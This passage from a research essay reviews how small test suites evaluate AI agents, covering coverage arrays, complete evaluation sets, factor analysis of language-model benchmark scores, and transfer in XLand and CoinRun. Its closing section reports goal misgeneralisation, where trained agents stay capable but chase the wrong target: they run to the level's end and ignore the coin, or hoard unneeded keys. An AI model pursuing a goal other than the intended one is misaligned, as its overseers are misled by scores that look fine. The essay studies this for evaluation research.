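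Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, applied the idea to a neural network that reads handwritten digits. They trained it on 9,000 upright images, then tested it on images rotated by 15 to 90 degrees. They described each image by four factors:

- which digit it shows;
- whether that digit normally has a closed loop;
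- how much of the image the writing fills;
- which of 25 regions it falls into when a second network compresses it to a few numbers.

Each image therefore has six pairs of values. Cody and colleagues separated the rotated images whose pairs had all occurred in upright images from those with at least one new pair. At 45 degrees, the network read 49% of the first group correctly and 18% of the second. The first group did better at every angle, so checking for new pairs did help identify harder images.

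But under the interaction rule, if no failure depended on more than two of these factors, success on the upright images should have carried over to rotated images with the same pairs. The network read 99% of new upright images correctly, but just 21% of the 6,848 images at 90 degrees that contained only familiar pairs.

Rotation alone is enough to cause most of these failures, so they don't seem to need a complicated interaction. The rotation angle wasn't one of the four factors, but the compressed image, which was, carried some information about it. When Cody and colleagues left out the compressed image, coverage no longer correlated with error. A network's failures may well involve few factors, but a covering array helps only if the tester has listed the right ones.

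Cody and colleagues report two objections that Li and colleagues made in 2019 to coverage measures for neural networks. The first is that most of the possible combinations are unnatural inputs that would never occur in practice. The second is that, in initial experiments, how thoroughly a test set exercised a network's internal parts did not correlate with the number of errors it revealed. Cody and colleagues answer the first by comparing two sets of actual images, instead of comparing one set with every conceivable combination. They also say their results falsify the second. That goes too far, because they measured combinations of image features and Li and colleagues measured activity inside the network, so both results can be right.

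Later evidence is mixed. In *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, Cody and Freeman (2023) acknowledge that the usefulness of coverage depends heavily on the dataset. They tried to reduce this dependence by using algorithms to learn the factors from the data. On six datasets, with combinations of two, three and four factors, the best learned factors beat the original ones in 10 of 18 comparisons and did worse in three. However, the algorithms learned from all the data, including the correct answers for the test items, which a tester wouldn't have for a new agent. Their measure also counts how many combinations from the training data are missing from a group of test items. A smaller group will generally miss more, so some of the difference between correctly and incorrectly classified items may only reflect the sizes of the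 two groups.

### Telling a given group of agents apart

A tester who can't list the relevant factors can start from the agents instead. In 2003, de Jong and Pollack, in *Learning the Ideal Evaluation Function*, asked how many tests it takes to compare a group of learners as well as all possible tests would. Write G(a, e) for learner a's result on test e. The test makes a distinction in favour of a over b if

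G(a, e) > G(b, e)

Favouring a over b and favouring b over a are separate distinctions, and they usually take different tests. A set of tests is a complete evaluation set for a group if, whenever any possible test would favour one member over another, some test in the set also favours that member over the other.

With n learners there are n(n − 1) possible distinctions, because each learner could have an advantage over each of the others. A complete set needs only one test for each distinction that can be made, so it never needs more than n(n − 1) tests. De Jong and Pollack round this up to n². For 50 learners the limit is 2,450 tests, whether the generator can produce a million tasks or 10⁵³.

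The limit is often far too high, since one test can make many distinctions. If 25 of the 50 agents pass a test and the rest fail, that test makes 25 × 25 = 625 distinctions. In the best case, eight tests are enough to make all 2,450. Suppose each agent passes exactly four of the eight, and no two agents pass the same four. Then for any two agents, each passes a test that the other fails. This is possible because there are 70 ways to choose four tests from eight, and only 50 agents.

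De Jong and Pollack's theorem assumes that one learner is better than another at some underlying ability exactly when it does better on some possible test. One learner dominates another on a set of tests or abilities if it does at least as well on all of them and better on at least one. Under the theorem's assumption, a learner dominates another on a complete evaluation set exactly when it dominates the other on the underlying abilities, even if nobody knows what those abilities are.

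To prove this, suppose a dominates b on the complete set. If b were better at some ability, then by the assumption b would do better on some possible test, and so, by completeness, on some test in the set. But a does at least as well as b on every test in the set, so b is not better at any ability. Since a also does better on at least one test, a is better at some ability and therefore dominates b overall. The argument in the other direction is similar.

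This is a strong result for small suites because it holds regardless of how many factors interact or whether the tester can name them. The tester learns only which agents can do something that others can't, not how often each agent succeeds.

The tests can also be hard to find. A random search will eventually complete the set if it has some chance of producing every possible test and keeps each one that makes a new distinction. That could take a very long time if the useful tests are rare, as they were for the 36 humanoid agents that random testing couldn't separate.

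De Jong and Pollack tried the search on artificial problems. In the hardest, each learner was a list of five numbers that it was supposed to increase, and each test checked only one of them. The tests evolved along with the learners, so they could easily end up checking only some of the numbers. Two of the four methods compared on this problem did neglect some numbers, and the learners got worse on them. The two methods that kept improving all five replaced a test only with an altered copy that made all the same distinctions and at least one more.

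### Nine opponents on two axes

Many tests measure the same ability at different levels of difficulty. Bucci, Pollack and de Jong (2004) use this to define a problem's number of dimensions in *Automated Extraction of Problem Structure*. An axis is a series of pass-or-fail tests in which any agent that fails one test also fails all the harder ones. An agent's position on the axis is the point where it starts to fail. The number of dimensions is the smallest number of axes needed for the agents' positions to show correctly which agents dominate which.

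A small version of the game Nim is an example. Two players take turns removing matches from one of two rows, one starting with one match and the other with three. There are 144 strategies, but many of them always produce the same results as each other. Merging these leaves six strategies for the first player and nine for the second. If the first player's strategies are the agents, the second player's nine strategies are the tests.

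Jaśkowski and Krawiec show in *Coordinate System Archive for Coevolution* that two axes are enough. One axis has three opponents of increasing difficulty, and the other has a single opponent. For example, only one of the six agents beats the two easier opponents on the first axis but loses to the hardest one and to the opponent on the second axis. Results against these four opponents therefore identify each of the six agents, and so determine its results against all nine opponents. De Jong also finds two dimensions, though his slightly different definition of an axis uses five opponents.

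A suite can stay small however many agents there are if the agents differ along only a few axes. This is the idealized counterargument to premise 4. With ten axes and 20 tests on each, an agent can get any of 21 scores (0 to 20) per axis, so 200 tests could separate 21¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³ kinds of agent.

But reducing Nim's nine opponents to two axes required all of the game's results. Working those out is possible for a game with four matches but impossible for XLand. With only a sample of agents and tests, the estimated dimension can be wrong, as Jaśkowski and Krawiec warn. When Bucci and colleagues ran their procedure on games whose dimension they knew, it gave the right number for some and too high a number for others.

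### The next agent

A complete evaluation set is complete only for the agents it was built from. Suppose a tester has agents A, B and C and three possible tests:

| Agent | Climb a ramp | Remember a colour | Use an object as a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| B | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| C | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| D, trained later | Fail | Fail | Pass |

For agents A, B and C, the first two tests form a complete evaluation set. A and C do better than B on the climbing test, and B and C do better than A on the remembering test. All three agents fail the tool test, so it can't distinguish them and the tester drops it from the suite.

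Suppose we add agent D, which can do something none of the other agents can but fails both of the remaining tests. The suite ranks D below all the others. Repeating the tests would not reveal D's ability, because D doesn't outperform any other agent on either one. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't cover D.

A test that every learner passes can be just as important to keep. *The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive* (De Jong) describes a system that discards a test because a harder one seems to make it unnecessary. A new learner then passes the harder test but would fail the discarded one. The new learner appears to dominate the old one and replaces it, so the system loses an ability without any sign of decline. Later hide-and-seek agents became much worse at object counting than early ones, and a suite could miss this if its designers dropped the counting test once early agents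 did well on it.

Adding the tool test makes the suite complete again for all four agents. In general, adding one agent to a group of n adds at most 2n distinctions, because the new agent may be better or worse than each of the others. The 51st agent would therefore require at most 100 additional tests. That is manageable if the tester knows which tests to add, but the results on the old suite don't show this.

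D adds a third axis because it can use tools but can't climb. If D could also climb, tool use would be a harder test on the same axis as climbing, at least for these four agents. The old suite would still miss the difference, but two axes would be enough. So a suite can become outdated even without a new dimension, if agents move beyond its hardest tests. Testers can often prepare for this by including tests too hard for any current agent, but preparing for an ability nobody has thought of is much harder.

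The n(n − 1) limit also doesn't help when a suite must be complete for every agent anyone might train, because the limit would then depend on the number of those agents, which is practically unlimited. Such a suite can be small only if the agents differ along few dimensions.

How quickly new dimensions appear therefore matters more than how quickly new tasks do. If the first 50 agents reveal ten dimensions and the next 500 reveal none, a fixed suite could be enough for a long time. If every tenth agent adds a dimension, the suite will miss more and more of them. Both are mathematically possible, so researchers have to find out which is true for a particular kind of agent. Even for noughts and crosses, Jaśkowski and Krawiec (2011), in *How many dimensions in Cooptimization?*, estimate the number of dimensions instead of deriving it from the rules. Testers can't measure how quickly dimensions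 appear with the fixed suite alone, because agents that differ only along a new dimension get identical results on that suite.

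## Do scores on different tasks move together closely enough for a few tests to stand for many?

A small suite can be enough if agents differ along only a few dimensions. To check this, researchers have to see whether agents that score well on one test also score well on others. The best data come from language models, because hundreds or even thousands of them have been tested on the same benchmarks. Their scores move together closely enough that a few tests can predict most of the others fairly well. How much a tester can rely on this depends on why the scores move together and how closely the next agent resembles the earlier ones.

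### From a table of scores to a general factor

Suppose five agents take three tests, each scored out of 100.

| Agent | Maze | Climbing | Fetching | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 25 | 32 | 32.3 |
| B | 35 | 50 | 32 | 39.0 |
| C | 40 | 50 | 62 | 50.7 |
| D | 55 | 50 | 52 | 52.3 |
| E | 80 | 75 | 72 | 75.7 |

Scores on the three tests tend to rise together. The correlation is 0.77 between maze and climbing, 0.76 between maze and fetching, and 0.79 between climbing and fetching. A correlation of 1 means the scores lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means they have no linear trend.

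Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the tests that captures the most variation between agents. In this table the best weights are almost equal, so the first component is practically the agent's average. Each test has a mean of 50. If we square every score's distance from 50 and add up the results, we get 3,880. If we first replace each agent's three scores with their average, we get 3,293, so the first component explains about 85% of the variance. A second component would capture as much of the rest as possible.

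Factor analysis starts from an assumption about where the scores come from:

score = test mean + loading × factor + specific part

The factor is a hidden quantity that each agent has more or less of, the loading is how strongly a test depends on it, and the specific part belongs to that test alone. With three tests and one factor, the correlations determine how much of each test's variance is shared. For the maze test the shared portion is

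(0.77 × 0.76) / 0.79 ≈ 0.74

and the same calculation gives 0.80 for climbing and 0.78 for fetching. So the factor explains about 77% of the variance, compared with 85% for the component, which also picks up some of what is specific to each test. A factor that accounts for much of the variation across many tests is a general factor.

Both percentages describe differences between agents. If all five agents had failed a fourth test, its scores would have zero variance, and neither method could measure what it has in common with the other tests.

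### How closely language models' scores move together

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the results of 29 language models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, explained 82% of the variance. The statistical fit was poor with so few models, but a second method better suited to small samples produced a similar grouping.

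Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied 77 models and found a simpler pattern, in which one component explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores and three explained about 97%. These figures are high partly because the study used only eight benchmarks, which allow at most eight components. In a harder test, they used only models weaker than GPT-3.5 to work out how scores on simpler, non-agent benchmarks relate to performance on agent tasks, and then accurately predicted GPT-4's agent performance from its simpler scores. This result supports the counterargument to premise 4 because success on simple tasks predicted success on complex ones.

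More recent analyses cover more models. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that one factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on 10 benchmarks. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, though 77% of the entries were missing. They report that two factors explain over 90% of the variation among models with complete results. This is limited evidence, because the largest complete set they could check covered 13 benchmarks but only six models, and the scores of six models can't vary along more than five dimensions. Their prediction experiment is more convincing. They hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the remaining data, with a median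 error of 4.6 points. By comparison, running the same benchmark with different software can change a score by more than 5 points. Predictions were best with two factors and got worse with more, but that may only reflect how many factors such an incomplete table can support.

*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) needed eight factors to describe the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. The factors often grouped tasks differently from how people would. Two question-answering tests, GPQA and TriviaQA, depended mainly on different factors, while a summarisation test was grouped with a mathematics test, perhaps because both demand exactness. Grouping tasks by factor has a practical advantage over grouping them by how similar they look, which failed for the Go programs that could handle one ring of stones but not the next.

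The number of factors depends partly on the threshold the analyst chooses. Maimon and colleagues added factors until the set explained at least 85% of the variance, so a lower threshold could have given fewer. The percentages aren't directly comparable between studies, because they also depend on the method. Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024) report in *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* that, for the same Danish test results, one principal component explains 75% of the variance and one factor explains 95%.

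### Predicting the tests that nobody ran

If scores move together, a tester can run a few tests and estimate the rest. Maimon and colleagues did this for 20 models they had left out of the analysis. They ran 12 of the 44 tasks, estimated each model's eight factors from the results, and used the factors to reconstruct its scores on all 44. The mean squared error was 0.095. If this was measured on the standardised scores their method uses, predicting the average score on every task would have given an error of about 1. One of the 20 models fitted the pattern poorly.

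Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that a model's scores on five well-chosen benchmarks can be used to predict the rest of its published scores with a median error of 3.93 points. This figure makes the method look more accurate than it is, because they chose the five using the same data and counted the five known scores as predictions with no error. They also tested the method on 27 models, using only data from before each model's release. The median error was 4.83 points with five known scores and 2.57 with ten, but these figures also count known scores as perfect predictions. With ten known scores, a model with 21 published scores would have ten "predictions" that were scores the method already had.

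The same idea works for the questions within a benchmark. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) estimates a model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with about 14,000 questions, from 100 of them, with an average error of under two percentage points. If a model gets half the questions right, a random sample of 100 would be off by about four points on average, and halving that error would take about 400 questions. Choosing the questions well and using earlier models' answers therefore reduces the number of questions needed by about three quarters compared with random sampling. Another method, MetaBench, keeps 3% of the questions from six benchmarks and preserves their overall conclusions, according to Zeng and Papailiopoulos.

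These methods rely on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. In a common version, a model with ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

p(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β)))

where β is the question's difficulty, α is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and c is the chance of guessing right. For a question with four options, c is 0.25. If α is 1 and β is 0, a model with an ability of 0 has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly, and a model with an ability of 2 has a 91% chance. Earlier models' answers are used to fit the values for each question. A new model's answers to 100 questions then give an estimate of θ, and the formula predicts how it would do on the other 13,900.

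The prediction's accuracy depends on whether the questions that were hard for earlier models are also hard for the new one. A single θ doesn't describe a model well if it is unusually good at law and bad at chemistry. More elaborate versions allow several abilities, but they still rely on earlier models' results to determine which questions require which ability.

### Models unlike the ones before

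Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods for predicting a model's full benchmark result from a subset of the questions, using 19 benchmarks. Fitting a regression to a random sample of questions worked better than most of the methods that select questions carefully. But all the methods relied on the new model being similar to the models used for fitting. For stronger models, accuracy fell markedly, and few methods beat simply averaging the results on a random sample. Zhang and colleagues developed a method that consistently beat the average, but the gains were modest, and they conclude that benchmark prediction fails at the frontier, where it is most needed.

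The margin of error for a random sample holds for any agent, because it depends only on how the tester drew the questions. Prediction methods get more precision from the same number of questions by also assuming something about the agent, and they lose that extra precision when the assumption is wrong.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that predictions based on other tasks can be much less accurate for one task than they are on average. The study used results from 4,395 models on 19 kinds of task, such as following a sequence of swapped objects or detecting sarcasm. For each task, Kearns estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, fitted a prediction to the lowest 80% of scores, and used it to predict the top 20%. The average squared error rose from 0.86 to 1.16. On one task, working out who is telling the truth, it rose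 tenfold, from 0.48 to 4.84. Some of that increase may come from the scale Kearns used, which stretches differences between scores near the maximum. Even so, a tester who looked only at the average would have missed the large error on this task.

This failure of the method is a problem for an open-ended generator, because the reason to test each new agent is that it may have learned something its predecessors had not.

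### Why the scores move together

If we measured the height and vocabulary of children aged 4 to 12, the two would correlate strongly because both increase with age. A child's height would help us guess their vocabulary, but a child who stopped growing would still learn new words. Correlations between models' scores can be interpreted the same way. They show which abilities have tended to occur together, but not whether those abilities are separate competencies, meaning that a model could have one without the other.

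For models, the obvious equivalent of age is scale. Ruan and colleagues found that their first component rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute within each model family. Burnell and colleagues found that their comprehension factor correlates at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Larger models may be better at both law and chemistry simply because they have learned more of each.

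Kearns tested how much of the correlation comes from model size. The average correlation between the 19 tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the part of each score that parameter count could predict. The remaining correlation could have other common causes, such as the amount and quality of training data. The leaderboard that supplied the scores also covered only 64 architectures, so many of its models were probably closely related.

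In an ordinary factor analysis of these scores, one dominant factor explained 72% of the shared variance. Kearns's preferred analysis, which included model size and assumed that scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability increases, gave three main factors, explaining 41%, 36% and 14%. The curve seems to have split the dominant factor, because assuming the curve without including size gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%). Kearns instead attributes the split to separating size from ability.

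For prediction, it may not matter why scores move together. If scale raises every score and developers keep scaling in the same way, a few tests will remain a good guide to the others. But they could be a poor guide to a model built differently. Holm and colleagues tested a small model specialised in Danish that did well at generating text but failed on knowledge and understanding. Burnell and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling. POET's specialised walkers are a more extreme case, since most couldn't cross most of the other walkers' courses.

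The choice of benchmarks could also make models look more uniform than they are. If researchers mostly write tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, a factor analysis can only detect what those tests have in common. Haznitrama and colleagues needed benchmarks with results for more than 100 models, which favours popular ones. They then adapted three kinds of test from neuropsychology, in which models complete visual patterns, search boxes for hidden tokens, and sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with average scores on standard benchmarks, so new tests with an unusual origin still mostly followed the general factor.

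Scores on the image version of the pattern test apparently did not track the standard average, with a correlation of only 0.09. They correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract patterns, though only six models had taken both. These samples are too small to support firm conclusions. With ten models, a measured correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

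### A factor that explains 90% and misses an ability

Even a very strong general factor can leave out something important. Suppose 24 agents take ten tests, each scored from 0 to 100. Each agent gets the same score on all of the first nine, and these scores have a standard deviation of 20 points across agents. The tenth test requires using an object as a tool. One agent, whose score on the other nine is exactly average, scores 100 on it, and the other 23 agents score 0.

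Each of the first nine tests has a variance of 20² = 400. The variance of the tool test is

(1/24) × (23/24) × 100² ≈ 399

The total is 3,999, and since the tool test is unrelated to the others, the general factor explains 3,600 of it, or 90%. A tester could therefore reasonably run just one of the other nine tests and use it to predict the rest. It would predict eight of them perfectly, but for the tool test the best available prediction is the average score of about 4 for every agent, which is 96 points too low for the only agent that can use tools.

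The usual summaries of accuracy would not reveal this, because the median error over all 240 scores is zero and the mean is 0.8 points. The problem also becomes harder to see as the ability becomes rarer. With one tool user among 100 agents, the variance of the tool test falls to 99 and the general factor explains 97% of the variation. Although the ability is just as important to anyone who needs to know about it, it accounts for less of the variation.

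A tester could catch the problem in this example by checking how well the factor explains each test separately, as Maimon and colleagues did. Their eight factors explained at least 62% of the variance on each of the 44 tasks, so no task was as isolated as the tool test. They also found that tests of sentiment were largely redundant, while tests of truthfulness and specialist knowledge were among those that added the most. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's data, a safety benchmark was among the five least closely tied to the main factor. If that pattern holds generally, a tester who drops the tests that contribute least to the main factor may drop some that matter most for safety.

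Checking each test can reveal an ability only if one of the tests requires it. Without the tool test, the general factor would have explained 100% of the variance in the other nine, and the agent that can use tools would have looked ordinary. Even perfect agreement among existing scores is therefore not evidence against an ability that none of the tests requires.

This limits how far the correlations support the counterargument to premise 4. They are good evidence that many existing tests are redundant and that a tester can often estimate a new model's typical performance from a few tests. But premise 4 is about competencies that appear later, and the correlations are informative about those only if new competencies keep developing alongside the old ones.

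### From Atari to generated worlds

The closest equivalent in reinforcement learning uses games made by people. *Atari-5* (Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter, 2022) collected published results for 62 algorithms on 57 Atari games and searched for the five games that best predict an algorithm's median score. Predictions from those five games are usually within about 10% of the true median. The choice of games matters, since seven games from a well-known earlier paper gave an error of about 39%. The best five also explained 71.5% of the variance in scores across all 57 games, and ten games explained 80%.

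The exceptions resemble the tool test. The five games were poor at predicting results on "hard exploration" games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where many algorithms do no better than random play. Skiing was negatively correlated with several other games (−0.51 with Ms. Pacman). It gives the whole score at the end, and an algorithm can easily end up racing downhill and ignoring the penalties. Aitchison and colleagues recommend testing hard exploration separately if it matters. They also prove that no score based on a subset of games can register every improvement, since two algorithms could score the same on the chosen games and differ on one that was left out.

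When they used their five games to estimate the scores in a later paper, the estimates were off by 19% on average, but the ranking of the four algorithms barely changed. They suspect the paper used different game settings. If so, even a modest change to the environment can make the predicted scores less accurate while leaving comparisons between algorithms mostly intact.

These results are less relevant to a single general agent than they might seem, because in this kind of Atari research an algorithm normally trains a new agent for each game. The correlations show that a learning method that works well on one game tends to work well on others, not that an agent trained on one game can play another.

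Similar analyses of agents trained in generated worlds appear to be rare. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that their method could be applied to Procgen, whose levels are generated, although people designed its 16 games. A factor analysis needs many different agents that have all taken the same tests, and training even one agent on the scale of AdA is expensive. Researchers could instead compare versions of one agent saved throughout its training. But most of its abilities would probably improve as training went on, which would produce a strong general factor whether or not they depended on one another. Some abilities might also decline. In hide-and-seek, counting got worse while navigation improved, so a navigation test would have been a misleading substitute for a counting test.

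## How far do skills transfer across a generated task space?

Transfer experiments train an agent on some tasks and then give it others. This tests the counterargument to premise 4 more directly than correlated scores do. If what the agent has learned carries over to similar tasks, a tester can test widely spaced tasks and infer the results for those in between.

### Spacing the tests

This inference depends on how quickly an agent's score can change from one task to the next. Suppose d numbers between 0 and 1 describe each task, such as the height of a wall or the speed of an opponent. Let the distance between two tasks be their largest difference on any one of these numbers, and write s(x) for the agent's score on task x, also between 0 and 1. The score is smooth with constant L if, for any two tasks x and y,

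|s(x) − s(y)| ≤ L · distance(x, y)

If an agent's score changes by at most L per unit of distance between tasks, and every task lies within a distance r of some test, then the agent's score on any task is within L · r of its score on the nearest test. This bound is much stronger than an estimate of the average score, which can miss rare failures.

The number of tests needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Suppose L is 1 and the tester divides each dimension into ten intervals of width 0.1, with a test in the middle of every cell. Every task is then within 0.05 of a test, so the tester knows every score to within five points. This takes 10² = 100 tests in two dimensions, but 10¹⁰ in ten. No other arrangement would need fewer tests for the same guarantee, because each test covers only a block 0.1 wide in every dimension. With 500 tests in ten dimensions, the blocks would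 have to be at least 0.54 wide, so the tester could know every score only to within 27 points at best.

A small suite can therefore give a useful guarantee only if the score changes very slowly or depends on few dimensions. If only two of the ten features affect the agent's score, 100 tests are enough again, provided the tester knows which two. The tester also has to know L, which can be large. An agent that always clears a gap of width 0.50 and always fails at 0.51 has an L of at least 100.

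Stooke and colleagues describe XLand as a smooth space and offer a proof for games. They define the distance between two goals as the share of combinations of true and false predicates in which one goal earns a reward and the other doesn't. A small change to the goals can then make only a small change to a game's exploration difficulty, which is the share of combinations in which no player earns a reward. They limit this change to 1 times the distance. Since they average the distance over the players, the multiplier should be the number of players, but the space of games is smooth either way. For competitiveness, their multiplier is 1/(1 − κ), where κ is the exploration difficulty. If 99% of combinations earn nobody a reward, this multiplier is 100, so the bound is nearly useless for the games where rewards are rarest.

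The researchers have measurements for worlds, but no proof. They altered 9-by-9 floor plans up to 30 times and compared the changes in tile heights and path lengths. The change in path lengths seemed to stay below a linear function of the change in tile heights. But they also found that altering a few tiles can greatly change how agents navigate a world, which they present as evidence of diversity.

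Counting the predicate combinations on which two goals differ doesn't measure how differently an agent will score on them. In one of XLand's hand-written tasks, the agent has to place a black cube and a yellow cube each near a purple one, while keeping black and yellow apart. These three conditions can be true or false in eight combinations, and only one of those meets the goal. To reach it, the cubes have to stand roughly in a row with purple in the middle, and the agent shuffled them for about 50 seconds before it found such an arrangement. Without the third condition, the agent could simply push the cubes together. Dropping that condition changes whether the goal is met in only one of the eight combinations, but it could change an agent's score enormously.

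### How many levels an agent needs

Whether a skill carries over to new levels depends partly on how many levels the agent trained on. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* measured this in CoinRun, a game where a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. Eight agents each trained on a fixed set of 100 to 16,000 levels, and a ninth got a new random level in every episode. With fewer than 4,000 training levels, agents did substantially worse on unseen levels than on familiar ones, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. The ninth agent did best on unseen levels, after training on about 2 million of the 2³² possible levels, or 0.05%.

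The same team tried a harder version with coins scattered across platforms, so that the agent had to explore. Agents again overfitted when trained on up to about 4,000 levels. Beyond a certain point, agents trained on more levels also scored higher on those training levels, which is unusual because a larger training set is normally harder to fit. The team's explanation is that with more levels, agents are more likely to learn skills that work across all of them.

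This is good evidence that tasks can share skills, but the number of competencies depends on the agent's training and network as well as on the game. An agent that has memorised 100 levels has something like 100 separate abilities, so passing one of those levels is poor evidence about the next. An agent trained on an unlimited supply of levels can finish the same 100 with a few general skills. A deeper network also did better on unseen levels at every size of training set.

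### Unseen games in XLand

XLand's test is more demanding than CoinRun's because the games are new as well as the levels. The final agent earned some reward on all but a few percent of the test tasks, and Stooke and colleagues found that people couldn't solve the remaining ones either. Most of these required the agent to make its opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor, and in one, a physics bug had put the object out of reach.

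That is a low standard, because a single rewarded step out of 900 meets it. The 42 hand-written tasks are more informative. The agent averaged 585 rewarded steps on them, at least 65% of what the best possible policy could earn. It had trained on about 700,000 games without playing capture the flag, yet it could cross to the opponent's base, take the cube and usually find its way back. The best agent of the previous generation could also reach the cube, but often got lost on the way back.

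Stooke and colleagues also had 13 saved versions of the final agent play hide-and-seek against one another. Later versions were better at both hiding and seeking, although hide-and-seek was not among the training games and the versions had never played one another before. A fixed test of hide-and-seek would therefore have detected progress the agent made on other games, as a defender of small suites would predict.

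Some of the agent's failures involved situations that its training worlds could not contain. It had never trained in a world with an inescapable pit, and when a hand-written task included a chasm, it fell in and got stuck. Its training worlds also always gave access to the upper floors. In one task without a ramp, the agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, froze the slab in place and walked up it. But it failed tasks that required several ramps. A random suite from the training generator would contain no chasms, however many tests it had, so it could never reveal the agent's weakness with them.

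A zero-shot test can also understate how close an agent is to acquiring an ability. Stooke and colleagues trained the agent for another 100 million steps, or about 30 minutes, on each of several hand-written tasks. Its average score rose from 39% to 77% of the 900-step maximum. Agents trained from scratch for the same 30 minutes reached 9% and earned nothing on most tasks. One task required leading a co-player, who was following the agent, onto a particular floor. The agent had never managed this before the extra training, but earned rewards consistently afterward.

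### Learning during the test

AdA can improve at a new task without further training. It gets several trials, and although the world resets after each one, AdA keeps its memory of earlier trials. According to *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, extra trials raised its score on more than 80% of the held-out test tasks. In a hand-written task called Wrong Pair Disappears, AdA tried different combinations of objects until it found one that worked, then repeated the solution more efficiently in later trials.

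The team compared AdA with human players on 30 hand-written tasks. Both improved over repeated trials on most tasks, and AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the players'. The scores themselves are harder to compare, because the players reported lag that may have held them back. Each side also solved tasks the other couldn't. AdA failed Spacer Tool, while the players failed a task called Small Workstation, All Rules Visible, probably because it needed very precise control.

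Experimenting until something works is a strong candidate for a single skill that covers a huge number of tasks. But a suite that allows only one trial per task wouldn't test it properly, and allowing many trials could hide an agent's inability to succeed on the first. The choice of suite therefore still matters, even though AdA succeeded on new tasks.

AdA agents of the same size also scored higher on held-out tasks when they trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks (50,000 worlds combined with 500,000 games) rather than 200 million (4,000 worlds and 50,000 games). The improvement was especially large at the 20th percentile, and the larger of two agents gained more. Even with the same number of tasks, a pool of simpler tasks could limit the benefit of using a larger agent. So the broad transfer that would justify a small suite seems to depend on a large and varied training pool, and results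 for one agent may not hold for another that trained on less.

### When the skill carries over but the goal doesn't

In all of these experiments, the score measures whether the agent succeeded, and a tester has to infer what it was trying to do. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this inference can be badly wrong. In ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end. When they moved it to random places, their trained agent still dodged obstacles and reached the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralisation: an agent stays capable in a new setting but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

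A tester could not have found this by running more ordinary levels. An agent that heads for the coin and an equally skilled one that heads for the right-hand end get the same score on every level with the coin at that end, so no such level makes what coevolution theory calls a distinction between them. The original generator varies the obstacles enormously but always puts the coin in the same place, and the coin's position is the one feature that would separate the two agents.

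Even with the coin moved, the score can be misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, an agent trained on 100,000 ordinary levels got the relocated coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters and lava.

A very small number of tests would be enough to reveal the problem, as long as someone thought to move the coin. If an agent that ignores the coin runs into it by accident 55.5% of the time, its chance of getting the coin in all of ten independent levels is 0.555¹⁰, or about 0.3%.

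More varied training helps, but the amount needed differs between games. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level could find coins anywhere. In a maze game where the cheese had always been in the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues enlarged the region where it could appear during training, but the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

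It isn't always clear which goal an agent should have learned. Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way. Its training was equally consistent with seeking yellow things and seeking lines, so a tester can call this a failure only after deciding which goal the designers intended.

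An agent can also learn a wrong goal that matches the reward only imperfectly in training. In another game, an agent used keys to open chests and earned a reward for each chest it opened. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so every key was valuable. When the test levels had twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests. It still earned rewards, so a tester who counted only opened chests could easily have missed the time it wasted on keys it didn't need.

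### Moving away from the training tasks

Randomly generated levels may all be fairly similar to those an agent trained on. In *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026) instead moved the test tasks away from the training tasks in equal steps. In one series, a simulated car drives from a start to a goal, and the start and goal both move by the same amount from each task to the next. They trained learning methods on the first five tasks in a series and tested them on the next fifteen.

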